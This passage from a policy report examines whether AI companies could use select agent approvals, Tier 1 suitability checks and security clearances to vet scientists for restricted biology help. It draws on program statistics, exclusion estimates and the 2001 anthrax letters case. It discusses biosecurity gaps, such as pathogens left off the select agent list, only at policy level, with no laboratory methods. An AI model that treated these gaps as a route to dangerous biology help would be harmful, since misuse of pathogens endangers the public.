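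If the Federal Select Agent Program confirmed only that a person was approved, an AI company could not tell whether that person was a virologist or a janitor. The program records each person's role and whether they have access to Tier 1 agents, the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. It could include the role in its answer, but every added detail would make the service more useful to someone looking for people with access to dangerous pathogens. The CDC limits routine access to its records to staff with government clearances. An AI company that kept the answers would build a partial list of these people, as it would if it collected letters.

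A signed digital attestation could reveal less. The programme would issue the scientist an electronic statement, such as "this person has select agent approval until 30 June", and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. The company would check the signature with a matching public key. Changing the name or date would invalidate the signature. The statement would not have to name the laboratory, and the programme would not need to know which AI company the scientist was dealing with.

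The signature would remain valid after the approval ended, so the company would need another way to learn of a withdrawal. The programme could issue attestations that expired after a week, or publish a coded list of cancelled ones for companies to check. Like the query service, either method would miss suspensions unless laboratories had to report them. The programme is also not yet ready to offer such a system, as the FBI's own application form does not accept digital signatures.

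Laboratories could sign attestations themselves, which would avoid the need for a government system. But the company would again have to work out whether the laboratory was registered.

None of the three routes would prevent a scientist from sharing an AI account. An impostor could also use someone else's genuine letter, or pass a query by giving a colleague's name, birth date and number. The company could reduce the risk of impersonation by checking a passport against the user's face and tying the account to one device. Tying an attestation to the device too would make the attestation harder to steal. But a scientist could still hand over the device or type in someone else's questions.

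### Controls that stay in the laboratory

The FBI check is only one of the controls on a person who works with select agents. Most of the others depend on the building, the materials or the employer, so they don't apply when that person uses an AI model at home.

| Control in a registered laboratory | When the same person uses an AI model |
|---|---|
| Locks and keycards keep unapproved people away from select agents, or an approved colleague escorts them | Anyone with the account details or an unlocked device can ask questions |
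| Entry logs record who came in and when | The AI company can log each request, but the laboratory doesn't see the log |
| An inventory can reveal that material is missing | Copying an answer leaves nothing missing |
| The programme must approve transfers of select agents in advance | The user can forward an answer to anyone |
| Inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced | The programme does not inspect AI accounts |
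| Staff must immediately report any theft, loss or release | The select agent rules create no duty to report a worrying conversation |

These controls keep the government informed about incidents in laboratories. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. A release can be as minor as a spill outside a safety cabinet, and none of that year's releases made anyone ill. The programme also notified the FBI of 14 security-related issues, including the nine losses. The laboratory later recovered the material in one of those losses, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. The system therefore picks up many small errors, which investigators can check for signs of something more serious.

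Some experiments need the programme's permission as well. A laboratory must apply before it deliberately gives a select agent a drug resistance that the agent is not known to acquire naturally and that could make the disease harder to control. The programme received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both involving modified botulinum toxin, and approved them. A scientist with FBI approval would not have to apply to anyone before asking an AI model how to do such an experiment.

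Training is a partial exception, because scientists keep what they have learned. Regulations in the eCFR require everyone with access to have appropriate education, training or experience, and laboratories must record how they confirmed that each person understood the training. An AI company could ask to see those records. The records would show that the person had learned to work safely with a pathogen, but a janitor's training would be very different from a virologist's.

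An AI company can record everything a user asks and everything the model answers, while a laboratory's entry log shows only that a scientist was in the room. But the company usually doesn't know what research the programme has approved, and the Responsible Official doesn't know what the scientist has asked the model. If the laboratory managed the accounts and could review their use, someone who knew the research could notice a request that didn't fit it.

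## How many people hold an approval, and who would be excluded

Few people hold an approval. On 31 December 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had approved 8,902 people, who worked at 230 registered entities. A company that made FBI approval a condition of advanced biology help would turn away everyone else. Almost all of them would lack approval because they had no reason to apply or no laboratory to sponsor them, and hardly any because they had failed the check.

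### Where approved people work

There were 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024. Universities have the most, followed by federal laboratories. The table counts approvals rather than people.

| Type of institution | Registered entities | Approvals | Share of approvals | Average per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 3,517 | 38% | 43 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 30% | 89 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 13% | 31 |
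| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 11% | 15 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 752 | 8% | 63 |

Companies have only 13% of approvals, although drug and biotechnology firms are likely customers for advanced biology help. APHIS, the agriculture department agency that helps run the programme, used census data in its rule *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) to count 4,714 US firms and non-profits doing biotechnology research and development. Even if all 39 registered companies and 12 registered non-profits were among them, about 99% would have no registered laboratory and so could not put a scientist forward for the check.

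The number of registered entities has fallen by about a fifth since the end of 2015, when there were 291, but the number of approved people has risen in recent years. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,367 at the end of 2021 and reported 8,599 in its key statistics for 2023 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024). The average registered entity had about 36 approved people in 2021 and 39 in 2024, so the work has become more concentrated.

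Comparing the total with 2015 is harder because the Federal Select Agent Program (2016) reported how many people passed the check that year (4,426), not how many held an approval at the end of it. In 2021 and 2024 there were a little over two holders for every approval granted that year. If the same was true in 2015, between 9,100 and 9,400 people held approvals then, and the total has changed little in a decade.

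In 2003, as the FBI prepared to take the first fingerprints, Brickley's *Select-agent security checks* mentioned procedures for "as many as 20,000 scientists", more than twice the current total. The estimate may have been too high, or laboratories may have given up their stocks once they saw what keeping them required.

### Why the number of scientists is smaller

The 8,902 people who hold an approval include support staff and officials as well as scientists. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General noted in 2005 that the first regulations defined access as the ability to enter a space where a laboratory uses or stores select agents. Someone who repairs the freezers there may therefore need approval. Responsible Officials account for at least 230 approvals, one for each registered entity.

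The programme's annual report breaks approvals down by institution but not by occupation, so the number of scientists among the 8,902 holders is unknown. The calculations below therefore assume either that all of them are scientists, which is certainly an overestimate, or that half are, which is only a guess.

Many of the scientists work on subjects far from human disease. The agriculture department was the main regulator for 37 of the 230 entities in 2024. The agents most often registered with it included Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, and two bacteria that attack crops. Other holders work in state public health laboratories, where the main task is often identifying pathogens in samples. They may need an AI model's help with vaccine design less than a biotechnology company that has never held a select agent does.

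### The list revision of January 2025

The number of people who need approval also depends on which agents are on the list. Congress requires the health and agriculture departments to review the list at least every two years. The latest revision took effect on 16 January 2025 and removed five agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can spread to people. The others were African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a crop pathogen.

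The health department expected only three entities to leave the program because of this change, even though the three *Brucella* species were the agents most often registered with the department in 2024. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) reports that 112 of the 236 entities registered that July had *Brucella* on their registration. Three had nothing else, and the department expected the other 109 to amend their paperwork.

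If three entities left, at the average of 39 people each, the number of holders would fall by about 116, or 1.3%. The loss could be larger, because laboratories that stay registered may also have staff who worked only on *Brucella* and no longer need access. No newer count appears to be available, so the pre-revision total of 8,902 is still the best figure.

More importantly, the revision shows the risk of basing AI access on the list. The health department removed *Brucella* because the infection rarely kills, seldom passes between people and responds to antibiotics. Supporters of the change also argued that regulation had hampered work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged people from entering the field. *Brucella* scientists who lost approval in 2025 had not become less trustworthy, and newcomers to the field will never get an approval. If AI access had depended on approval,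 a decision meant to make *Brucella* research easier would have taken a research tool away from *Brucella* scientists.

### A rough estimate of exclusion

The share of scientists an approval requirement would exclude depends on which scientists are counted. In recent years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted about 20,000 microbiologists, about 35,000 biochemists and biophysicists, and well over 100,000 medical scientists, who study diseases and ways to treat them. Because the last figure has varied, this report uses a range of 150,000 to 220,000 for the three occupations together.

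The number of life scientists worldwide is much less certain. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in all fields in 2018. If between a tenth and a fifth of them work in the life sciences, there are roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million life scientists.

Dividing the number of holders by the size of each group gives the share of that group an AI company could serve. For the three US occupations, the highest estimate is 8,902 ÷ 150,000, or 5.9%. The lowest is 4,451 ÷ 220,000, or 2.0%, which assumes that only half the holders are scientists and uses the larger total for the occupations. The other rows use the same method.

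| Comparison group | Approximate size | Share with approval | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US microbiologists | 20,000 | 22–45% | 55–78% |
| US microbiologists, biochemists and medical scientists | 150,000–220,000 | 2–6% | 94–98% |
| Life scientists worldwide | 0.9–1.8 million | 0.2–1% | 99% or more |

All three rows probably understate exclusion. They count every scientist with an approval as a member of the comparison group, but some are veterinarians or plant pathologists. The problem is worst in the first row, which would be right only if every approved scientist were a microbiologist. The US employment figures also leave out many professors, whom the government classes as teachers, and most graduate students, although academic institutions have more approvals than any other kind of institution.

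The rounding makes little difference to the conclusion. Even if every approval holder belonged to a group, they would make up at least half of it only if it had no more than 17,804 members.

The right group to count depends on the restriction. The worldwide figure fits a company that sells its model internationally and blocks most professional biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The three US occupations fit a restriction on subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design for American customers, because biochemists and medical scientists ask about these subjects, as do microbiologists. The microbiologists alone better fit a restriction on growing and handling pathogens.

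The AI companies expect to deal with far more scientists than the FBI has checked for the select agent programme. OpenAI has planned 100,000 free places for scientists, and Anthropic has offered 10,000 seats. If every approved person took a place, including janitors, they would fill about 9% of OpenAI's places or not quite all of Anthropic's. These offers span many fields, and a physicist has no need for restricted virology help, so the comparison doesn't show how many places a biology restriction would affect.

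### The people left out

A computational protein designer is probably the clearest case of a scientist who would be excluded. Such a scientist might use AI to design an antibody that sticks to a virus, then pay another company to make and test it. Molecular design is one of the subjects that still trigger Anthropic's switch to a weaker model, so the designer has a use for vetted access. But no one involved qualifies for an FBI check if the work doesn't require possessing a select agent.

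A vaccine researcher can be ineligible for approval because of the particular virus they study. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, or clades. Clade I is on the select agent list, but the health department has excluded clade II since 2012 because it does not consider that clade a severe threat. Two researchers could therefore be developing vaccines against the same disease and asking a model nearly identical questions, but only one would be eligible. Laboratories can also ask the programme to exempt a weakened strain of a listed agent, so a scientist who chooses such a strain because it is safer may have no approval.

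DNA synthesis companies employ people to screen orders so that customers can't buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. When software flags a sequence, a screener has to work out what it does and whether the customer has a plausible use for it. The screener's questions to an AI model would look alarming, since they would be about suspicious sequences and how they might cause harm. Yet screeners don't normally go through an FBI check, because they read sequences rather than handle pathogens.

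Hospital microbiologists sometimes handle select agents without approval. Diagnostic laboratories are exempt from registration if they secure any select agent they find, report it, and then destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024 unregistered laboratories accounted for about 320 (23%) of the 1,391 diagnostic identifications reported to the health department's side of the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme also recorded 190 releases at unregistered laboratories that year, after which 876 people received medical checks or treatment. These people needed advice about a dangerous pathogen more urgently than most users of an AI model do, and the rules would not have required them to hold an approval.

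Scientists outside the United States are the largest excluded group. The programme regulates American laboratories, so a virologist in Germany or Brazil can normally get approval only by coming to work at one. An AI company that required approval would exclude nearly all of its biology customers abroad.

Independent researchers have no employer to sponsor them, and becoming a registered entity themselves is expensive and can take years. The health department estimates that registration takes 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months, at a cost of about $29,000 in labour, not including the cost of a suitable laboratory. Of the seven new registrations the programme approved in 2024, one application dated from 2019 and another from 2022. Small biotechnology companies would face the same obstacles, and they would still need a genuine plan to work with select agents.

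### Would a narrower restriction solve the problem?

An AI company could require FBI approval only for a small set of the most dangerous biology questions and use a lighter check, or none, for the rest. Far fewer people would then need approval, and a larger share of them would already have it.

Requiring FBI approval works well for some questions, such as practical ones about growing and handling live Nipah virus, which kills 40–100% of the people it infects. Only eight entities were registered to hold the virus when the health department wrote its 2024 rule, and everyone with access to it in their laboratories needs FBI approval, except escorted visitors. A company that restricted only these questions would therefore exclude almost no American scientist who does that work. The 94–98% estimate would not apply, because most biochemists and medical scientists would never ask such questions.

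The restriction would still exclude foreign laboratories. This matters a great deal for Nipah because the known human outbreaks have been in Asia. Scientists in Bangladesh and India have at least as much reason to study the virus as those in the United States, but American approval could not be used to recognise them.

The restriction would also have to stay narrow. A vaccine designer needs no approval to work with a single Nipah virus surface protein, because the protein cannot cause an infection by itself. If the company extended its rule from live virus to the behaviour of viral proteins, the rule would cover this designer and many others like them. The same would happen if it covered questions about how antibodies recognise a virus or which mutations might help the virus escape them. Those questions are among the ones that worry AI companies most, but people working on vaccines, antibody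 drugs and disease surveillance all have reasons to ask them.

So the reply succeeds where the restricted questions are closely tied to handling listed agents in American laboratories. Fewer of the relevant users hold an approval when the questions are less related to that work. A company would have to decide which questions to restrict by how dangerous they are, and the select agent list is an unreliable guide to that.

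### Where the list and AI risks don't match

The select agent list names specific pathogens and toxins, but many worrying AI capabilities apply to pathogens in general. A model that can predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity may be useful for a listed virus, an unlisted one or one that does not yet exist. The table compares some pairs of related agents.

| On the select agent list | Not on the list |
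|---|---|
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | H2N2 influenza, the subtype behind the 1957 pandemic |
| SARS-CoV-2 deliberately given virulence genes from the original SARS virus | SARS-CoV-2 itself |
| Monkeypox virus, clade I | Monkeypox virus, clade II |
| Lassa fever virus, carried by rodents | Andes virus, a hantavirus carried by rodents |

When deciding which agents to regulate, the government considers factors such as how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, whether treatments or vaccines exist, and how easy the agent is to produce and to alter genetically. It decided not to add Andes virus and three other hantaviruses because they spread only to a limited extent between people and are hard to grow in a laboratory. These are sensible reasons to leave stored samples of a virus unregulated, but weaker reasons to let an AI model answer any question about it, since a capable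 model might help someone overcome those limitations.

H2N2 is a more troubling gap. A member of the public asked the health department why H2N2 was not a select agent, citing government researchers' view that the 1957 strain would probably cause another pandemic. The department replied that it would keep reviewing the list and made no change. Working on H2N2 therefore does not give a scientist an approval to show an AI company, although the company might well consider questions about H2N2 more dangerous than questions about many listed agents.

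Synthetic biology widens the gap. One commenter suggested that the programme consider overseeing genetic material that someone could use to create all or part of a select agent. The programme already regulates some genetic material, including certain sequences that encode botulinum toxin. The health department accepted that new technology is making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically and promised to review the risks further, but did not change the rule. Another commenter argued that a list could no longer deal with engineered and unknown threats, and proposed a system based on levels of risk instead. The department answered in the Federal Register that Congress requires it to maintain a list, but said it might consider adding more tiers.

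The list also changes slowly. Officials first asked for public comments on the latest revision in March 2020, and the changes took effect almost five years later. An AI company may need to change its restrictions within weeks of finding that a new model can do something dangerous. If it tied access to the list, it would have to wait for the government to update it or accept that its credential and its restrictions covered different things.

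If the company accepted any approval, it would also admit scientists who might have no training or professional interest in human viruses. Many agents are on the list because they could damage farming. *Ralstonia solanacearum*, which causes a wilt disease in crops, was the third most commonly registered agent in 2024 at laboratories overseen mainly by the agriculture department. A scientist approved to work with it has passed the same FBI check as one who works with Ebola virus, and so would gain access to restricted help with human viruses.

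Some agents are also regulated more strictly than their danger alone would justify. The health department concluded that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin did not meet the standard for Tier 1. It kept them there because the toxin itself belongs in Tier 1 and laboratories would struggle to apply two sets of rules to one experiment. This makes sense for an inspector, but it gives an AI company little help in deciding which questions about the bacteria are safe to answer.

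Scientists can also possess small amounts of some toxins without registering. The 2025 revision raised the limit for certain conotoxins, found in the venom of cone snails, from 100 to 200 milligrams, which the health department based on models of how much toxin an attacker would need. A researcher who stays below the limit needs no FBI approval, however much they know about the toxin. An AI company has no equivalent limit, because the same instructions can be used to make a small amount or, with enough equipment and materials, a much larger one.

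## The anthrax letters and the checks added for the most dangerous agents

The FBI check looks for recorded events in a person's past. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must also assess whether each person is fit to work with those agents, before granting access and for as long as the person has it. This requirement came largely from the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded were sent by a scientist who had worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory for two decades.

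### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five of them died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes a seven-year investigation that considered more than 1,000 possible suspects.

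By August 2002 it was widely known that one of the people under investigation was Steven Hatfill, who had worked until 1999 at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters. In 2007, investigators used genetic tests developed for the case to trace the spores to a single flask at the institute. They ruled Hatfill out because he had never had access to the rooms that held it.

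Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, had created and maintained the flask's contents. The investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the flask and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. They also pointed to his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before each mailing. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he died of an overdose in July 2008.

No court tested the evidence, and parts of it remain in dispute. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the science used in the investigation. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) examined the reliability of the techniques and the conclusions the FBI drew from them, but not Ivins's guilt. The reviewers found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented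 Anthrax Attacks* (2011), a public radio report, quotes a summary of their view that this evidence "alone is not enough to prove" that Ivins was the attacker.

The case therefore also depends on investigators having correctly ruled out everyone else. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes two 2002 security reviews of the institute and reports that security was spotty and many people had access to anthrax. Such wide access makes it harder to be sure that no one else took spores.

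In 2011, a panel of mostly psychiatrists, authorised by a federal judge to study Ivins's mental health, reported that his history added to the circumstantial evidence against him. This is weak evidence of guilt, because a psychiatric history can't show who posted a letter. The panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had also advised the FBI during the investigation, and a commentary in The Hospitalist warned that such dual roles can bias an expert's opinion. The panel's other main conclusion, that the Army's vetting had missed important information about Ivins, depends much less on whether he was guilty.

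### What his vetting missed

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the case in 2009. Its account shows that Ivins came through several kinds of vetting:

| Check | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | During the FBI investigation | He kept it |
| Polygraph interview about the letters | During the FBI investigation | He passed |
| The Army's personnel reliability programme for biological work | November 2007 | The Army certified him, at about the time it barred him from its high-containment laboratories |

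GAO does not mention an FBI security risk assessment. The check did not exist in 2001, so the letters do not show that it failed. From 2003 the law required it for everyone with access to select agents, including military laboratory staff. Ivins could enter the high-containment laboratories until November 2007, so he almost certainly passed it. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, its analysts approved someone who had already carried out a biological attack.

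Clearing Ivins would not have been careless, because investigators did not focus on him until 2007 and seeing a psychiatrist is not one of the nine grounds for refusal. Hatfill would have been at greater risk of losing access if he had applied in 2003, because the government can refuse people whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism.

The panel thought a more thorough investigation would have stopped Ivins. Lake (2012), a blogger who followed the case, reproduces the panel's numbered findings. According to the panel, Ivins already had a diagnosable mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980, and if the Army had known his history, it would have disqualified him from the Secret clearance he needed for access to anthrax.

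Information about Ivins's psychiatric problems was not hard to get. He left them off his annual medical forms, CBS News reported, but he had signed several waivers that would have let the Army see his records. The background investigators either missed the gaps and inconsistencies or did not pursue them. They did not request the available records, interview him to clear up his answers, or press his clinicians when their replies were incomplete. Some of the clinicians withheld important information, and several who treated him before 2001 did not know he had a clearance.

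Asking Ivins's doctor might not have helped either. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 recommended committing him to hospital because he appeared to be a danger to himself and others, yet still believed he should have full access to agents such as anthrax. The panel recommended that clinicians with no previous connection to the employee make such assessments.

Some of the warning signs were visible at work. In December 2001 Ivins tested and cleaned parts of an office he thought might be contaminated with anthrax, without recording it or telling his superiors. He later admitted that this broke the rules. He took more unauthorised samples in April 2002, and an Army investigation described his conduct. In March 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest civilian staff award for their work on the anthrax vaccine. In his last months, colleagues saw his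 condition deteriorate but did not report it.

These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and the panel already knew the FBI's allegations when it read the file. The panel did not claim that such a history predicts an attack. None of its members believed there is a psychological profile of a bioterrorist, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The records gave the Army good reason to refuse a clearance, but many people with similar records will never harm anyone.

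### The debate over a national reliability programme

Within months of Ivins's death, the White House asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to ensure that people with access to select agents were reliable. One option was to require every laboratory to run a personnel reliability programme. The US government developed these programmes for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. The programmes can include a full background investigation, a review of medical records, psychological tests, polygraphs, random drug tests and continuing reports from supervisors and colleagues. The Defense Department had already set out rules for a biological version in 2006.

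NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national programme, calling it "unnecessary at this time". The board found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify people who posed a threat. It also doubted that methods designed for nuclear material would suit biology. A laboratory can count its plutonium, but a scientist can take a tiny sample of bacteria and grow more without leaving an obvious gap in the inventory. Most select agents also occur in nature, so even perfect control over laboratory staff would leave other ways to obtain them.

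The board also worried about driving researchers away. Almost all select agent research is unclassified, and much of it takes place at universities. Talented young scientists could choose a field with fewer rules, and some of the work might move abroad. Those who stayed could become isolated from other scientists, which the board thought might even increase the risk of an insider attack. Defence scientists and academics told GAO that intrusive programmes can also damage morale by treating everyone as untrustworthy.

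The board concluded that existing controls were adequate without studying the case that had prompted the question. Nobody had briefed it on how the Army had vetted Ivins, and the behavioural panel did not report until almost two years later. The board's point that psychological and other tests lacked supporting evidence still holds, since one missed case doesn't show that such tests work in general.

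The board wanted a stronger FBI check and a workplace culture in which staff felt responsible for security, instead of a national programme. It reported that the FBI had recently begun checking approved people's names against certain databases about every six months, which would catch some problems between renewals. The board's later advice, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, emphasised good management and careful hiring. It did not recommend video monitoring for general use, or a rule that nobody works alone.

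The case for monitoring people after they were hired was stronger, because a better entry check would not catch someone who became dangerous later. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) pointed out that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had passed their initial screening.

### Tier 1 agents and suitability assessments

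The board also advised the government to shorten the select agent list or divide it by risk, because the same strict controls applied to agents that differed greatly in danger. President Obama took up this idea in a 2010 executive order. Two years later the health and agriculture departments created Tier 1 for agents whose misuse could cause mass casualties or other severe damage. *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study by Georgetown University researchers, counts 13 agents in the original group. The government has since added a relative of the anthrax bacterium, in 2017, and Nipah virus, in the latest revision.

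Tier 1 includes the pathogens that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. It also includes foot-and-mouth disease virus, which mainly threatens livestock. At the end of 2024, 119 registered entities (52%) had Tier 1 agents on their registrations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

The rules for these laboratories are a compromise. The government made personnel reliability a legal duty, as supporters of a national programme wanted, but let each laboratory design its own system. Before giving someone access to a Tier 1 agent, the laboratory must have both the FBI-based approval and the result of its own suitability assessment. Both requirements apply to support staff as well as scientists, and to anyone who escorts a visitor.

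The laboratory's duties continue once the person has access:

- It must keep assessing whether the person is suitable.
- It must have procedures for staff to report problems that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and must train them to use those procedures.
- It must hold a briefing every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.
- It must limit who can enter the laboratory outside normal working hours.

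The regulations let the employer decide which records to examine and how serious a problem must be before someone loses access. One laboratory might run credit checks and drug tests, while another might rely on references and regular conversations with a supervisor. Both could comply, so an AI company that learned only that a scientist had passed would not know how thorough the check was.

The programme's annual report doesn't give the number of people who have been through a suitability assessment. If the 119 laboratories with Tier 1 agents have the overall average of about 40 approvals each, they have about 4,800 in total. The number assessed could be lower because some staff at these laboratories work only with other agents, or higher if Tier 1 laboratories are larger than average.

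### How much passing a check changes the odds

The value of any check to an AI company depends on how many dangerous people it stops. Suppose it stops a share *s* of would-be attackers and a share *f* of everyone else. Among those who pass:

odds of being an attacker = original odds × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of attackers who get through, and the bottom is the share of everyone else who does.

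For the FBI check, *f* is about 0.4%, the refusal rate in 2024. Using that rate treats everyone refused as harmless, which makes almost no difference if attackers are very rare. No study measures *s*, so the table uses two assumed values, 10% and 50%. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 applicants are would-be attackers.

| Assumed *s* | Multiplier | Attackers who pass, out of 10 | Share of people passing who are attackers |
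|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.9 ÷ 0.996 = 0.90 | 9 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.996 = 0.50 | 5 | About 1 in 20,000 |

The multipliers depend almost entirely on *s*. If the FBI refused twice as many harmless people, they would still be about 0.91 and 0.50. The low refusal rate therefore shows that the check turns away few legitimate applicants, but not that the people who pass are much safer than applicants in general.

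The value of *s* probably varies with the kind of attacker. It could be fairly high for someone with a serious conviction or known links to a terrorist group. It is probably close to zero for an employed scientist with a clean record whom nobody suspects, the kind of attacker the FBI believed Ivins to be. The checks may also deter some attackers from applying. Counting them would raise *s*, but a fair calculation would then have to add the legitimate scientists who are deterred to *f*.

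An AI company also has to consider how much more harm an attacker could do with access to the restricted answers. At an *s* of 50%, the chance that a given user is an attacker falls by half. If access more than doubled the harm an attacker could cause, an approved user would still pose a greater expected risk than an unchecked user of the public model. At an *s* of 10%, the same would be true if access increased the harm by just over 11%.

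### Do suitability assessments find problems?

A suitability assessment ought to have a higher *s* than the FBI check, because supervisors and colleagues can notice changes that are never recorded in a database. The Ivins case offers some support for this because, if the panel was right, a determined employer could have found the disqualifying information using the waivers it already had.

But the same case shows how a programme can exist without working. The Army certified Ivins into its reliability programme shortly before or after deciding that he should not enter its most secure laboratories. According to GAO, a review by the armed services in December 2008 concluded that their policies had met or exceeded every federal and Defense Department requirement. The behavioural panel mostly described failures to ask questions and follow up on the answers, which good written policies do not prevent.

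Beyond this one case, there is very little evidence on whether such measures work. GAO knew of no evaluation of whether monitoring staff, or other measures against insiders, were effective. Sixteen years later, *Trimming tiers* still found no mechanism for evaluating whether the select agent rules reduce risk. Attacks are too rare to provide a test, because a laboratory could go for decades without one whether or not its programme worked. Assuming Ivins was guilty, GAO counted one attacker in about 60 years, among several thousand scientists and technicians who had the opportunity.

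Laboratories could measure more common events, such as how often staff report concerns and how many of those reports lead to a suspension. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes the number of people the FBI restricts each year but no similar figures for suitability assessments. Such figures would show whether a programme had found any problems, though they would not prove that it had prevented an attack.

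The evidence on whether people were deterred from research is better, but hard to interpret. According to GAO, 10,365 people had approval through the health department alone at the end of 2008. At the end of 2024, the total for both departments was 8,902, so the number of approved people had fallen by at least 14%. The burden of regulation may have driven some people away, as the advisory board had feared. But the government also cut the list from 79 agents to 66 in 2012, and laboratories may have become more careful about whom they put forward.

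The Tier 1 rules do not seem to have led an especially large number of laboratories to give up these agents in recent years, because the share of laboratories with Tier 1 agents has stayed at around 50% since 2015. That share would not reflect laboratories that gave up the agents when the rules first took effect, or scientists who never entered the field. *Trimming tiers* argues that the cost of the rules discourages research on these agents and could leave fewer experts to respond to an outbreak.

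Stricter assessments would also reduce privacy. The behavioural panel wanted employees to consent to the release of their complete medical records as a condition of keeping access. Those records might have exposed Ivins's omissions, but the requirement might also lead other scientists to avoid treatment, so that their illnesses got worse and their employers knew less about them. If a strict psychiatric standard excluded 10% of harmless staff, about 480 of an estimated 4,800 people would lose access to Tier 1 agents. Even if it also excluded half of the attackers, the odds that someone who passed was an attacker would fall by only about 44% (0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56).

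On this evidence, an AI company has some reason to prefer a scientist with Tier 1 access to one with only the FBI check, because employers are supposed to monitor scientists who have Tier 1 access. But the company has no basis for saying how much safer that scientist is.

### Could an employer pass its judgement to an AI company?

A laboratory could tell an AI company that a scientist is currently in good standing, without revealing the medical or personal information behind its decision. This would be simple, but the company would be relying on a standard it hadn't seen. It could ask laboratories to describe their suitability programmes and accept only programmes that met certain requirements. But then it would be inspecting those programmes, which it has no legal authority to do and probably lacks the expertise for.

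A change in status would be harder to interpret. Employers assess whether someone can work safely with dangerous agents as well as whether they can be trusted. A scientist might temporarily lose access to the agents because of a bereavement or a new medicine that causes drowsiness, but neither is a reason to stop them asking an AI model about viral proteins. Without an explanation from the laboratory, the AI company might treat an ill employee as a security threat, but giving one would disclose the employee's private health information.

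Sharing the judgement could also make it less reliable. Suitability programmes depend on staff reporting their own problems and their colleagues'. A scientist already worried about losing laboratory access would have another reason to keep quiet if the same report also meant losing access to a research tool. Employers might hesitate to vouch for anyone in writing if they feared being blamed for what that person later did with the model.

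These problems are smaller if the employer controls the AI accounts. The AI company would give the laboratory a fixed number of accounts, and the laboratory would decide which staff could use them, as it does with keycards. If a supervisor became concerned about someone, the laboratory could disable that person's account and keycard without having to tell the AI company why. It could also leave the account open if the problem affected only the person's ability to handle pathogens safely.

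The AI company would still rely on the laboratory to act on what it noticed, which the Army failed to do with Ivins. The company could require the laboratory to regularly review who has an account, and could withdraw all of the accounts if the laboratory ignored clear warnings. This arrangement would not require Tier 1 status. Any employer that supervised its scientists closely could offer it, including the many vaccine and drug companies that have never held a select agent.

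## Security clearances and transport-worker checks in the United States

Besides select agent approval, an AI company could consider the federal checks on people who handle classified information, enter ports or drive lorries carrying dangerous chemicals. These checks cover far more people than select agent approval does, and the government has rules for accepting a check that someone has already passed.

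### How a clearance investigation works

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information if their job requires it. People cannot apply on their own; an agency or contractor has to start the request for a specific role, according to a recruitment company's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones, 2026).

The applicant fills in a 136-page questionnaire about relatives, jobs, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and much else. An investigator checks the answers and reports to the agency, which decides whether to grant the clearance. For a Top Secret clearance, the investigator also interviews the applicant and speaks to neighbours and colleagues, which FBI analysts don't do when they check select agent scientists. In the spring of 2026, the average investigation took 57 days at the level that includes Secret clearances and 82 days at the level that includes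 Top Secret, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reforms.

Officials judge the results of a clearance investigation against 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. They weigh how serious and how recent a problem is, and whether the person has changed. An old conviction that would automatically bar someone from select agents might not stop them from getting a clearance. The decision covers more of a person's life than the FBI check, but an outsider who learns only the result can't tell what officials chose to overlook.

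Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated systems search government and public records and people follow up on the alerts. The main investigating agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The queue of alerts requiring investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

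### Accepting another agency's decision

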